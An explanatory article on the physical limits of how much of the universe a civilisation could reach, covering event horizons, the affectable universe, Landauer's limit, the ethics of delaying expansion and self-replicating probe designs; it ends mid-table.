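# Physical limits on how much of the universe a civilisation or other agent could reach and reshape

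## Expanding space, light cones and horizons

Physics limits how far a civilisation could send messages, machines or settlers, however good its engineering. Nothing travels through space faster than light, and space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are passing out of reach even of light. Stars also burn out, and energy that could have done useful work spreads into waste heat. If the standard account of cosmology is right, an agent starting from Earth today, or from anywhere else, can therefore reach and alter only a finite part of the universe, and can do only a finite amount with what it finds there. Cosmologists worked out most of the relevant physics to establish what telescopes can see. A smaller literature, by physicists and philosophers, applies the same equations to what a civilisation could do.

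### Light cones in a universe that does not expand

In physics, an event is a single place at a single moment, such as where and when someone switches on a lamp. On a graph with position on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, the light moving left and right from the lamp traces a V. Adding a second dimension of space turns the V into a cone. The cone's surface and interior make up the event's future light cone, which contains every place and time that a signal from the event could reach at or below the speed of light. The past light cone is the same shape upside down, and contains everything that could have influenced the event.

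Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) begins with the flat, unchanging spacetime of special relativity, where the future light cones of any two events eventually overlap. If two people a billion light years apart send light signals towards each other at the same moment, the signals meet halfway after 500 million years. Greater separations lengthen the wait, but no place is permanently out of reach.

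### Stretching space

The distances between far-apart galaxies are growing. A galaxy twice as far from us recedes twice as fast, as marks on a stretching rubber band would. Hubble's law expresses this as v = HD, where v is the recession speed, D is the distance and H is the expansion rate at the time in question. The present value of H is the Hubble constant, H₀.

Cosmologists track the expansion of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of large-scale distances at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now, was 0.5 when galaxies were half as far apart, and approaches zero as we look back towards the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. Proper distance is the distance between two objects at a given moment, and it grows as space expands. Comoving distance is proper distance divided by the scale factor. When a reaches 2, a galaxy now 10 billion light years away will be at a proper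 distance of 20 billion light years, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion. Galaxies therefore keep roughly fixed comoving positions, and these positions can serve as a map grid.

How a(t) will grow depends on what space contains. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the main ingredients today are matter and dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion accelerate. Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2026), in *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)*, a review for particle physicists, recommend values of 31.5% for matter and 68.5% for dark energy. Ordinary matter makes up only about 5% of the total, and the rest of the matter is dark matter, known from its gravity. These shares vary slightly with the data used. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, puts matter at about 31.5% using one combination of measurements and at 30.2%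 when survey data on the spacing of galaxies are added.

Einstein's equations relate the square of the expansion rate to the density of everything in space. For a flat universe with the recommended values, and leaving out the tiny contribution of radiation, the relation is

H² = H₀² × (0.315/a³ + 0.685).

The first term represents matter, which becomes less dense as space expands. When distances double, the same amount of matter fills eight times the volume. The second term represents dark energy, whose density stays constant in the standard model. Matter's share of the total density falls to about 5% at a = 2 and to less than 1% at a = 4. From then on, H is practically constant at √0.685, or 83%, of its present value, so distances grow exponentially, by the same fraction every year.

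The doubling time is ln 2 divided by that final H. It is about 12 billion years with the H₀ that Cortês and colleagues recommend, 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). The value of H₀ is disputed. Measurements that use pulsating stars and supernovae in comparatively nearby galaxies give about 73, while *The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the disagreement, gives 67.19 from three microwave experiments combined. Using 73 shortens the doubling time to a little over 11 billion years, so the dispute shifts the limits by several per cent without changing their nature. A change in dark energy over time would matter far more, but Cortês and colleagues regard the existing hints of one as "not securely established".

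### Why light covers a finite distance in infinite time

Light always passes its immediate surroundings at speed c. On the comoving map, however, it slows down, because each unit of the map corresponds to more and more real distance. During a short time dt light crosses a proper distance c dt, which is c dt/a(t) on the map. The whole comoving distance that it covers between two times is the sum of these steps:

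χ = ∫ c dt / a(t).

χ stays finite as the upper limit goes to infinity only if a(t) grows quickly enough. In an idealised universe where distances double every 12 billion years, light leaving Earth now covers about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years. It covers half as much, about 4.3 billion, in the next 12 billion years, then 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never exceeds it. The true limit is somewhat lower, 16.5 billion by Ord's calculation, because the matter still present makes today's expansion rate higher than the eventual one.

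In a universe that contained only matter, the scale factor would grow as t^(2/3), the steps would shrink too slowly for the sum to converge, and light could eventually reach any galaxy. Expansion puts galaxies permanently out of reach only if it keeps accelerating.

A beam of light sent from Earth keeps moving away, and its proper distance from Earth grows without limit and at an increasing rate. But the galaxies ahead of it recede too, and it never reaches those beyond a certain comoving distance. In flat spacetime, the future light cones of any two events eventually overlap, but accelerating expansion can prevent this. A signal sent today can cover a comoving distance of at most 16.5 billion light years, so if two events happen today more than 33 billion light years apart, nothing that results from one can ever meet anything that results from the other.

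### What does not expand

Atoms, planets and galaxies do not grow with the scale factor. Ord compares such systems to two weights joined by a strong spring on a stretching rubber sheet. The spring holds the weights at a steady distance, slightly farther apart than they would be if the sheet were still. *Cosmological perturbations on local systems* argues that objects in a local system respond only to the gravity of the matter there, electromagnetism and the repulsion due to dark energy. On this account, the expansion of the wider universe is not an additional force, as the analogy might suggest. *The influence of the cosmological expansion on local systems* instead describes expansion as acting on all scales, with an effect too small to matter even in clusters of galaxies. Both descriptions give the same answer about which galaxies will stay together.

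The repulsion of dark energy grows with distance while gravity weakens, so around any mass M there is a radius at which they cancel. *The many boundaries of the stratified dark matter halo* (2026) gives it, in units where c = 1, as

r = (3GM/Λ)^(1/3),

where G is the constant of gravitation and Λ, the cosmological constant, measures the strength of dark energy. Matter that drifts outwards past this radius never falls back. For the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller companions, *The frozen outskirts* (2025) derives a mass of 2.47 × 10^12 suns from the motions of nearby galaxies, close to the sum of separate estimates for the two big ones. The formula then yields about 1.5 megaparsecs, or 4.9 million light years, and *Multiscale Cosmic Curvature* (2025) gives the same radius. The Milky Way and Andromeda are roughly 2.4 million light years apart, comfortably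 inside.

A galaxy must lie inside the radius to remain gravitationally bound, but this does not quite guarantee it, because the galaxy might still be moving outwards fast enough to escape. According to *Problems of cosmology on small scales of the Universe* (2026), galaxies within about 1 megaparsec of the Local Group's centre are in a collapsing region, while those farther out are joining the general expansion.

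According to Nagamine and Loeb's *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, a roughly spherical region stays gravitationally bound for ever if its average density today exceeds the cosmic mean by more than about 17.6 times that mean. They estimate the Local Group's excess at around 260 times the mean, far above this threshold. The threshold ignores any inward motion that matter already has, and in their simulation a few particles below it still ended up bound.

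The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster, lies some 50 million light years away, and its gravity has already given the Local Group some motion towards it. Nagamine and Loeb started their simulation from a reconstruction of the galaxies around us and ran it 84 billion years forward. The comoving distance between the Local Group and Virgo shrank somewhat, mostly in the first 30 billion years, and then stayed fixed, while the proper distance grew exponentially. The simulation represented the Local Group with only eleven particles, so it shows the path coarsely but is still a fair guide to the outcome.

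*The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure* (2007) suggests that the Local Group would not join Virgo even without dark energy. Its simulations compare the standard model with a universe of equal matter density and no dark energy, and the Local Group fails to join Virgo in both. Without dark energy, the two separate at a roughly constant speed and light could always cross the gap, whereas dark energy eventually makes the gap impassable.

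### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

Taking the integral for χ from the Big Bang to the present gives the radius of the observable universe, the region from which something could have reached us by now. Taking it from the present to the infinite future gives the event horizon, the limit of what a signal sent now could ever reach. Cosmologists usually define the event horizon as the distance beyond which events happening now will never affect us. The two definitions agree because light takes equally long in either direction. The Hubble sphere is defined separately, by the radius c/H at which Hubble's law gives a recession speed equal to the speed of light.

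| Boundary | What lies inside it | Calculation | Comoving radius today (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the observable universe | Places that can have affected us by now | ∫ c dt/a, from the Big Bang to now | 46.4 billion light years |
| Event horizon | Places that a signal sent now can reach | ∫ c dt/a, from now onwards | 16.5 billion light years |
| Hubble sphere | Galaxies that recede more slowly than light | c/H | 14.4 billion light years |

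The observable universe is much larger than the region within the event horizon, so astronomers can photograph many galaxies that nobody on Earth can affect any longer. The light in those photographs set out long ago, when the galaxies were nearer, and the light they emit now will never reach Earth.

Most of the confusion concerns the Hubble sphere, beyond which galaxies recede from us faster than light. *Expanding Confusion*, by Davis and Lineweaver, collects 25 misleading or easily misread passages from textbooks, popular books and research papers, several by eminent physicists. A common error is to assume that recession cannot exceed the speed of light and to "correct" Hubble's law with formulas from special relativity. Those formulas apply to objects moving through space. A distant galaxy is more or less at rest in its own neighbourhood and does not overtake light there, while the space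 between it and us expands. The mistaken correction also predicts how bright exploding stars should appear at great distances. Davis and Lineweaver compared this prediction with supernova data and ruled it out at 23 standard deviations.

We can see galaxies that are receding faster than light. On the figures that Davis and Lineweaver use, every galaxy whose light has stretched by a factor of more than about 2.5 on its way to us is now receding faster than light, and astronomers had already observed hundreds of them when the two wrote. The matter that emitted the cosmic microwave background now recedes at 3.2 times the speed of light. Other writers accept that galaxies recede faster than light but conclude that we cannot see them. Davis and Lineweaver found this mistake in a textbook comparison with ants on an inflating balloon, and in a paper on the future of life by the physicists Lawrence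 Krauss and Glenn Starkman, which treats the Hubble sphere as a permanent limit to observation.

Light leaving Earth today can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light. One example is a galaxy 15 billion light years away, just outside our Hubble sphere, which recedes at about 1.04 times the speed of light. A pulse sent towards it today starts outside the Hubble sphere centred on that galaxy, so the proper distance left to cover grows at first. But H is falling, so the sphere's radius, c/H, is increasing from 14.4 billion light years now towards about 17 billion. The pulse recedes from the galaxy slowly enough that the growing sphere overtakes it. Once inside the sphere, the pulse gets closer to the galaxy and eventually reaches it. For a galaxy 17 billion light years away today, the sphere never overtakes the pulse, so the light never arrives.

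The Hubble sphere is easily confused with the event horizon because the two would coincide if expansion were exactly exponential. H would then be constant, and the Hubble sphere would stop growing. In the standard model, expansion is approaching this state, so the textbook shortcut of treating the two as the same will be correct in the far future. At present, it leaves out galaxies that light can still reach.

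### Free energy and the price of erasing a bit

An agent that reaches a place needs energy to do much there, and some forms of energy are more useful than others. The air in a sealed room at a uniform temperature holds plenty of heat, but that heat cannot drive an engine, because an engine needs somewhere colder to send its waste heat. Physicists measure this with entropy, S, which increases with the number of microscopic arrangements a system could have while looking the same from outside. Free energy, the part of the energy that can still do work, equals U − TS for a system with energy U at a fixed temperature T. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, so free energy cannot be recovered once it is used.

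Computation draws on this stock too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. *The physics of forgetting* illustrates this with a single particle in a box divided by a partition, where the left side stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to the left whichever side it started on. When the partition is removed, the particle roams the whole box. A piston then pushes it back into the left half, slowly and at constant temperature. This takes kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The work leaves the box as heat, and the surroundings gain the entropy that the memory loses as its two possible states become one. Landauer's principle generalises the result: erasing one bit at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy,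 whatever the device. *The thermodynamic cost of reliability and low temperatures* adds that this figure applies to a bit whose value is wholly unknown, and that the energy must be free energy, since heat from surroundings at the same temperature cannot drive the erasure.

Experiments since 2012 support Landauer's principle, including the test with tiny magnets in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014). Its exact meaning and universality are still disputed, as *What Is the Temperature?* (2020) notes. Copying a bit into blank memory need not dissipate any energy, and a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid the principle's minimum energy loss altogether, which is the idea behind reversible computing. *Correlations and Work Statistics in Critical Quantum Systems* (2022) puts present machines many orders of magnitude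 above that minimum.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule of free energy can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The microwave background is now at 2.7 kelvin. A computer that could shed its waste heat at that temperature would need at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit, and could erase about 110 times as many bits with the same joule. The background's temperature falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so the minimum energy per bit will keep falling until the surroundings reach the horizon temperature, a tiny lower limit that theory assigns to the event horizon itself.

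## A light signal sent today: the affectable universe

As far as Ord knew, cosmologists had never named the region within the event horizon, so he called it the affectable universe. "Affect" here includes even extremely weak influences. Photons from today's television broadcasts will travel towards the region's edge for ever, but they will be so thinly spread and so stretched by expansion that perhaps no instrument could detect them. Spacecraft would reach less of the region because they are slower than light.

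### Deriving the radius

On Ord's figures, an unobstructed ray of light that left our location at the Big Bang would cover 62.9 billion light years of comoving distance in infinite time. It would have covered 46.4 billion by now, leaving 16.5 billion. A ray that leaves Earth today can also cover 16.5 billion, because all light covers comoving distance at the same rate at any given moment. The first ray would thus have covered about three quarters of its total distance in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, including 19.3 billion light years in the first billion years, when space had expanded much less.

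The remaining 16.5 billion can be worked out by hand. Ord's inputs are a Hubble constant of 1/(14.4 billion years), 30.8% matter and 69.2% dark energy. He also includes about 0.01% radiation, which is negligible from now on. The distance is χ = ∫ c dt/a, taken from today to the infinite future. It becomes easier to handle with x = 1/a, which is 1 today and falls towards 0 as space grows. Since a grows at the rate aH, each step c dt/a equals −c dx/H, and the radius in billions of light years is

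r = 14.4 × ∫₀¹ dx / √(0.692 + 0.308x³).

An infinite stretch of time has become an interval from 0 to 1, and five values of the function are enough.

| x | Scale factor, a = 1/x | 1/√(0.692 + 0.308x³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (today) | 1.0000 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.1030 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1700 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.1980 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.2021 |

The curve is nearly flat, so the average of the values at the two ends of each of the four strips is a good estimate of the curve's height across that strip. These averages are 1.0515, 1.1365, 1.1840 and 1.2001, and their mean is 1.143. Multiplying by 14.4 gives 16.46 billion light years. Simpson's rule, a more accurate method, weights the five values by 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1 and divides the sum by 12. Multiplying that result by 14.4 gives 16.50 billion light years.

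Calculating the 46.4 billion light years used earlier takes more work, because the early universe changed so fast that the calculation needs finer steps and must include radiation. For this, Ord recommends a spreadsheet of some 6,000 rows, in which the scale factor a rises from one millionth to one million by about half a per cent per row.

The answer changes slightly with the inputs. The same calculation gives 16.7 billion light years with the values that Cortês and colleagues recommend, and about 15.4 billion with the Hubble constant raised to 73.

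### What lies inside

To count the galaxies within this radius, Ord multiplies its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year (a cube one million light years on each side). He gets 17.5 billion and rounds up to 20 billion, because surveys may have missed many small, faint galaxies. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. At the same density, the observable universe holds around 400 billion galaxies, so we can affect less than 5% of what we can in principle observe. This percentage is more secure than the counts because it depends only on the two radii, and (16.5/46.4)³ is 4.5%.

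Much of the matter in the affectable universe may be useless. About 98% of it is dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. The stars alone would still supply enormous power. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by whether they use the power available to a planet, a star or a galaxy, and earlier writers tried to add "the universe" as a fourth level. Ord proposes the affectable universe instead, with a power of about 4 × 10^46 watts, a billion times the output of the Milky Way.

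Astronomers can tell from a galaxy's light whether it lies inside the affectable universe. The expansion of space stretches light on its way to us, so that its wavelength on arrival is 1 + z times the original, where z is the redshift. A higher redshift means that the light left earlier, from a galaxy that is now farther away. The integral above, taken from x = 1 to x = 1 + z, gives the galaxy's present distance. This distance reaches 16.5 billion light years, the edge of the affectable universe, at a redshift of about 1.8. Light with this redshift left its source about ten billion years ago.

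*The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, also puts the limit at about 1.8. It adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one small patch of sky, are already beyond this limit. *A Map of the Universe*, an earlier calculation, gave 1.69.

Light sent now would reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Many of today's stars will have burnt out by then, but the smallest will still be shining and new ones will still be forming. A reply could reach Earth only from galaxies within 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe.

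### Seeing farther than we can reach

The observable universe grows as light from more distant places arrives. Its radius will approach 62.9 billion light years. Ord calls the region within that radius the eventually observable universe, and it has about two and a half times the volume of what we can observe today.

However long we waited, we would see only part of the history of each galaxy that comes into view. For a galaxy at half this radius of 62.9 billion light years, the last light that can ever reach us left 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang. An observer here would see the galaxy's development slow and its image fade and redden as it approached that age, without ever reaching it. After about two trillion years, expansion would have stretched even newly arriving gamma rays to wavelengths longer than the eventually observable universe is wide. The radius is therefore a theoretical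 limit, and practical observations would fall far short of it.

An observer who travelled would see farther in the direction of travel. Someone who approached the edge of the affectable universe at nearly the speed of light could in theory receive light from places 16.5 + 62.9 = 79.4 billion light years from Earth. Ord calls everything within that distance the ultimately observable universe, and says he has never seen it discussed elsewhere. No single observer could see all of it, because each could still see only 62.9 billion light years. But its edge is the relevant limit when philosophers ask whether a theory concerns things that we could never observe even in principle.

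### What a year's delay costs

While the observable universe grows, the affectable universe shrinks. Its comoving radius is now falling by one light year per year, and the shell lost each year holds about three galaxies on average. In practice, galaxies leave in clumps, because the members of a group or cluster go together. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is three times 1/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. Ord gives the cumulative loss for longer delays:

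| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The integral provides a check on the table. In 10 billion years the scale factor will be about 1.88, so the integral for light leaving then runs only from x = 0 to x = 0.53. This gives a distance of 9.1 billion light years, which encloses 17% of the volume that light sent today can reach and agrees well enough with the table. By the time in the last row, expansion will have isolated the Local Group, leaving 55 galaxies within reach out of 20 billion.

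In *The precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste", even though we lose three galaxies a year. He argues that the loss should be measured as a share of our potential, and in a delay of 50 million years we would lose only 1%.

The table counts galaxies but omits the energy they radiate uncollected. Ord responds that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation able to exploit this would lose relatively little by not collecting the starlight. A civilisation that depended on starlight would lose more from delay than the table shows.

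### Counting lives instead of galaxies

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonisation. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. Future machines might draw enough power from one star for 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and still estimates a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

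This loss is different from the one in Ord's table. It occurs even if no galaxy leaves our reach, because stars give off light that nobody uses.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being that results, should care far more about safety than about how fast technology advances. An existential catastrophe would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such an event would forfeit the entire future, whereas a delay forfeits only part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

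The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* adds a rough estimate by Paul Christiano. The universe is some ten billion years old, so we should not expect its resources to lose more than about one part in ten billion of their value per year, or a billionth over a decade. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth of the value, a million times as much. The entry also warns that many writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause, whereas Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay.

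### When waiting pays

Ord says that a year's delay would be worth it for an improvement of one part in five billion in the speed of spacecraft, in the chance of surviving until launch, or in the quality of what a civilisation achieves in each galaxy. These comparisons fit into one formula. Let p be the chance of survival, f the top speed of the spacecraft and q the average value achieved per galaxy. The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of f. For small changes, a delay of T years is then worthwhile if

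Δp/p + 3Δf/f + Δq/q > T / (5 billion).

Because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of speed, a gain in speed of only about one part in 15 billion would make up for a one-year delay, so Ord's figure is cautious. Raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would bring 6% more galaxies within reach, enough to justify waiting some 300 million years. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is a relative gain of 1.25% and would justify waiting about 60 million years. For a pessimist who puts the chance of survival at 20%, raising it to 21% is a relative gain of 5% and would justify a longer wait.

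These calculations leave out the risk of going extinct while waiting. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord infers from fossils that natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century, and notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A steady risk of one in a million per year would be 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost each year. A civilisation that waited a million years at that risk would have only a 37% chance of surviving, a much greater expected loss than the 0.02% of galaxies in Ord's table. Very long delays therefore make sense only for a civilisation that has first made itself very safe.

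The decision to wait another year therefore depends on whether waiting lowers the total risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a model by Binder that addresses this for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some risks, such as asteroid impacts, build up while we remain exposed to them, but others come from making a dangerous transition and may shrink with preparation. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as preparation raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the year's background risk reduces it. The retreat of the galaxies would add a loss of one part in five billion for that year, too little to change the decision.

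Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares delay and survival without assuming any settlement of space. He plots the value that humanity realises at each moment and takes the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. A delay moves the rest of the curve to the right. If an outside event, such as the death of the Sun, fixes the end date, a delay of δt costs about

(v_end − v_now) × δt,

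because humanity gets an extra period at today's level and loses one at the final level. A proportional improvement in the chance of survival is worth that proportion of the entire area, which grows with the length of the future, whereas the cost of delay does not.

On this model, if value is high and roughly constant for most of the future, a year's delay in a million-year future loses about as much value as a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of survival. In a future of only 1,000 years, the loss would match a one-in-a-thousand reduction, and speed would compete seriously with safety as a priority. Speed would also matter more if value rose to a brief peak far above its average.

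The result changes if humanity causes its own end, for instance through an invention that people will eventually make. Delaying all progress by a year would then delay the end by a year too. Humanity would gain an extra year at the present level and lose nothing from its later history, so the delay would be a benefit as long as life now is worth living. Ord leaves open whether this kind of end is more likely than one set by outside events. The galaxies retreat at the same rate whatever we do, but the loss from each year of delay is so small that even a modest chance of a self-inflicted end could outweigh it.

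### Values that change the result

All these comparisons assume that value can be added up across people and times, and that a benefit counts equally whenever it comes. Many economists instead apply a pure time preference, which gives later benefits less weight simply for being later. At 1% per year, postponing the whole future by one year loses 1% of its value, 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach during that year. A percentage point of risk is then about as bad as one year's delay. Galaxies that take a billion years to reach would count for practically nothing, so the size of the affectable universe would hardly matter.

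Bostrom thinks his conclusion can survive some discounting, but his ten-million-year trade-off holds only if the discount rate is constant and no more than about one part in a billion per year. Ord, like most moral philosophers, rejects pure time preference. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else, such as a member of a future generation, receives a benefit.

How much it matters to lose galaxies also depends on one's view of population ethics. If additional people add less value the more people there are, a future spread over 19 billion galaxies may be hardly worse than one spread over 20 billion. Losing galaxies then matters even less, and survival still matters, though no longer in proportion to the number of galaxies. Ord's framework requires assigning value to particular times and adding it up, which is impossible on a view that ranks futures by the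 average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. If they were mostly bad, failing to create them would be no loss.

Someone could accept all of this and still refuse to trade three certain galaxies for a one-in-five-billion improvement in the odds of survival. Whether to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs is itself disputed, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) devotes a section to the question. Refusing that trade has little effect on Bostrom's main comparison, which concerns changes of whole percentage points.

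The sharpest disagreement comes from person-affecting views, which count only effects on people who already exist or will exist anyway. On these views, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If there is some chance that people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, the stakes are far larger, but speed matters as well as safety, because these people may die of old age during a delay.

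Bostrom's 2026 paper works out this position for superintelligence. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left without the technology and about 1,400 with it, provided that it cures ageing and does not kill everyone. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 then exceeds 40. When the model includes safety improvements over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

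In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting view only as one component of a more plausible ethics. It concedes that people also care about their children's lives, which would favour a longer wait. Bostrom leaves the impersonal case, in which future generations count too, for later work.

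## Sending probes to every reachable galaxy

Light sent today can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, but using a galaxy's stars requires sending machinery there. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation around one star could send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within range. They calculate that a swarm of solar collectors could gather the energy needed for the launches in about six hours.

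None of the hardware exists. Armstrong and Sandberg call their approach exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever already happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence. They also assume that machines can take over any task people can perform, including building more machines. If factories can build factories, the size of a project matters much less.

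### A payload of 30 grams

A von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination, so only one needs to arrive in each galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg call the self-copying part the replicator, and use "probe" for everything that leaves the launcher, including the rocket.

Robert Freitas designed such a machine in 1980. Its replicator would weigh 500 tons and would need 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would collect fuel slowly. Freitas made very cautious assumptions, so Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as an upper bound. A theoretical molecular assembler would weigh only about 4 × 10^-18 kilograms, but nobody knows how to build one. Living things such as acorns lie between these extremes. The smallest acorns weigh one gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory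 for making more acorns.

Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for the machine, including its manipulator arms and the artificial intelligence that runs it. DNA stores about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so they expect the software and blueprints to weigh no more than a few grams.

### Carrying the brakes

The launcher can stay at home, but the probe must bring whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an ordinary rocket and leave out cleverer methods, such as braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed as

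Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass that remains afterwards and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. If the engine turns a fraction η of its fuel's mass into energy, then u/c = √(2η − η²).

For fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, they use η = 0.000787, which gives u/c = 0.0397. To stop from half the speed of light, the rocket needs ln(m₀/m₁) = artanh(0.5)/0.0397, or about 13.8. The ratio of the masses is then about a million, so 30 grams of payload requires some 31 tons of rocket. The same calculation gives the other starting masses:

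| Speed to shed | Antimatter (u = 0.567c) | Fusion (u = 0.0843c) | Fission (u = 0.0397c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31 tons |
| 80% of c | 0.21 kg | 13.6 tons | 32 million tons |
| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tons | 2.9 × 10^27 kg |

The last entry is a mass greater than Jupiter's. Armstrong and Sandberg choose fission at 50% of the speed of light, fusion at 80% and antimatter at 99%, and round the masses up to 35 tons, 15 tons and 5 kilograms.

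The exhaust speed appears in an exponent, so small changes in it have large effects on the mass required. The fission figure assumes that the engine extracts 90% of the energy available in its uranium, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their claim to be conservative is weakest here. Halving the engine's efficiency would raise the mass from 31 tons to about 9,600. *Space races* (2018), a follow-up report by Sandberg, uses a more optimistic exhaust speed for fusion, u = 0.119c, which would cut the mass from 13.6 tons to about 300 kilograms.

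### Dust and spare probes

At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms strikes with 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive a blast of this size and repair lesser damage, but that any heavier grain destroys it. If a probe with frontal area A travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, it should meet dAρ of them. Its chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ), so the number of launches for one expected arrival is

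R = exp(dAρ).

In their design, the probe folds up while it coasts, so that its front covers one square centimetre. On the longest trips at 99% of light speed it should meet about 3.4 dangerous grains, which makes R about 31, and they send 40 probes to every galaxy. For the farthest galaxies, their formula gives only about a 73% chance that at least one of the 40 arrives, although they write that this number guarantees an arrival. The odds are much better for nearer galaxies. The estimate is pessimistic in some respects, because the expansion of the universe thins the dust and slows the probe.

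For the slower craft R is below 2, so the plan is to send two to each galaxy. The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is hard to accept here, because 35 tons of uranium that narrow would form a rod some 18 kilometres long. A wider craft would hit more dust, though a heavy one could also carry shielding and withstand bigger impacts. Sandberg later found that for heavy probes braking is usually a bigger problem than dust.

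Armstrong and Sandberg say dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable parts of their design. They warn that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to leave even the Local Group. But their own formula implies that with ten times the dust, 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough to reach galaxies up to 1.3 billion light years away, a tenth of the original distance.

### Mercury, sunlight and the launch

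The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The scenario starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power is used to lift rock into space, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, which take five years to build and put in place. The new collectors send power back to the mine.

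The first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 300 megawatts, enough to lift 33 kilograms of rock per second. In five years, that yields material for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. At that rate of growth, about six five-year cycles cover the whole sphere. *Eternity in six hours* gives 31 years in its full calculation, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four. Because growth is exponential, a less efficient start would add only a few cycles.

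Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, then accelerate the probes with an assumed efficiency of 50%. Each probe flies straight to its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer this to hopping from star to star, because a longer trip takes hardly any more energy and every detour loses time. A few staging posts outside the Milky Way would let probes avoid its dust and reach galaxies hidden behind it. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends machines to the stars around it, so two or three generations are enough to occupy nearly every star.

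| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
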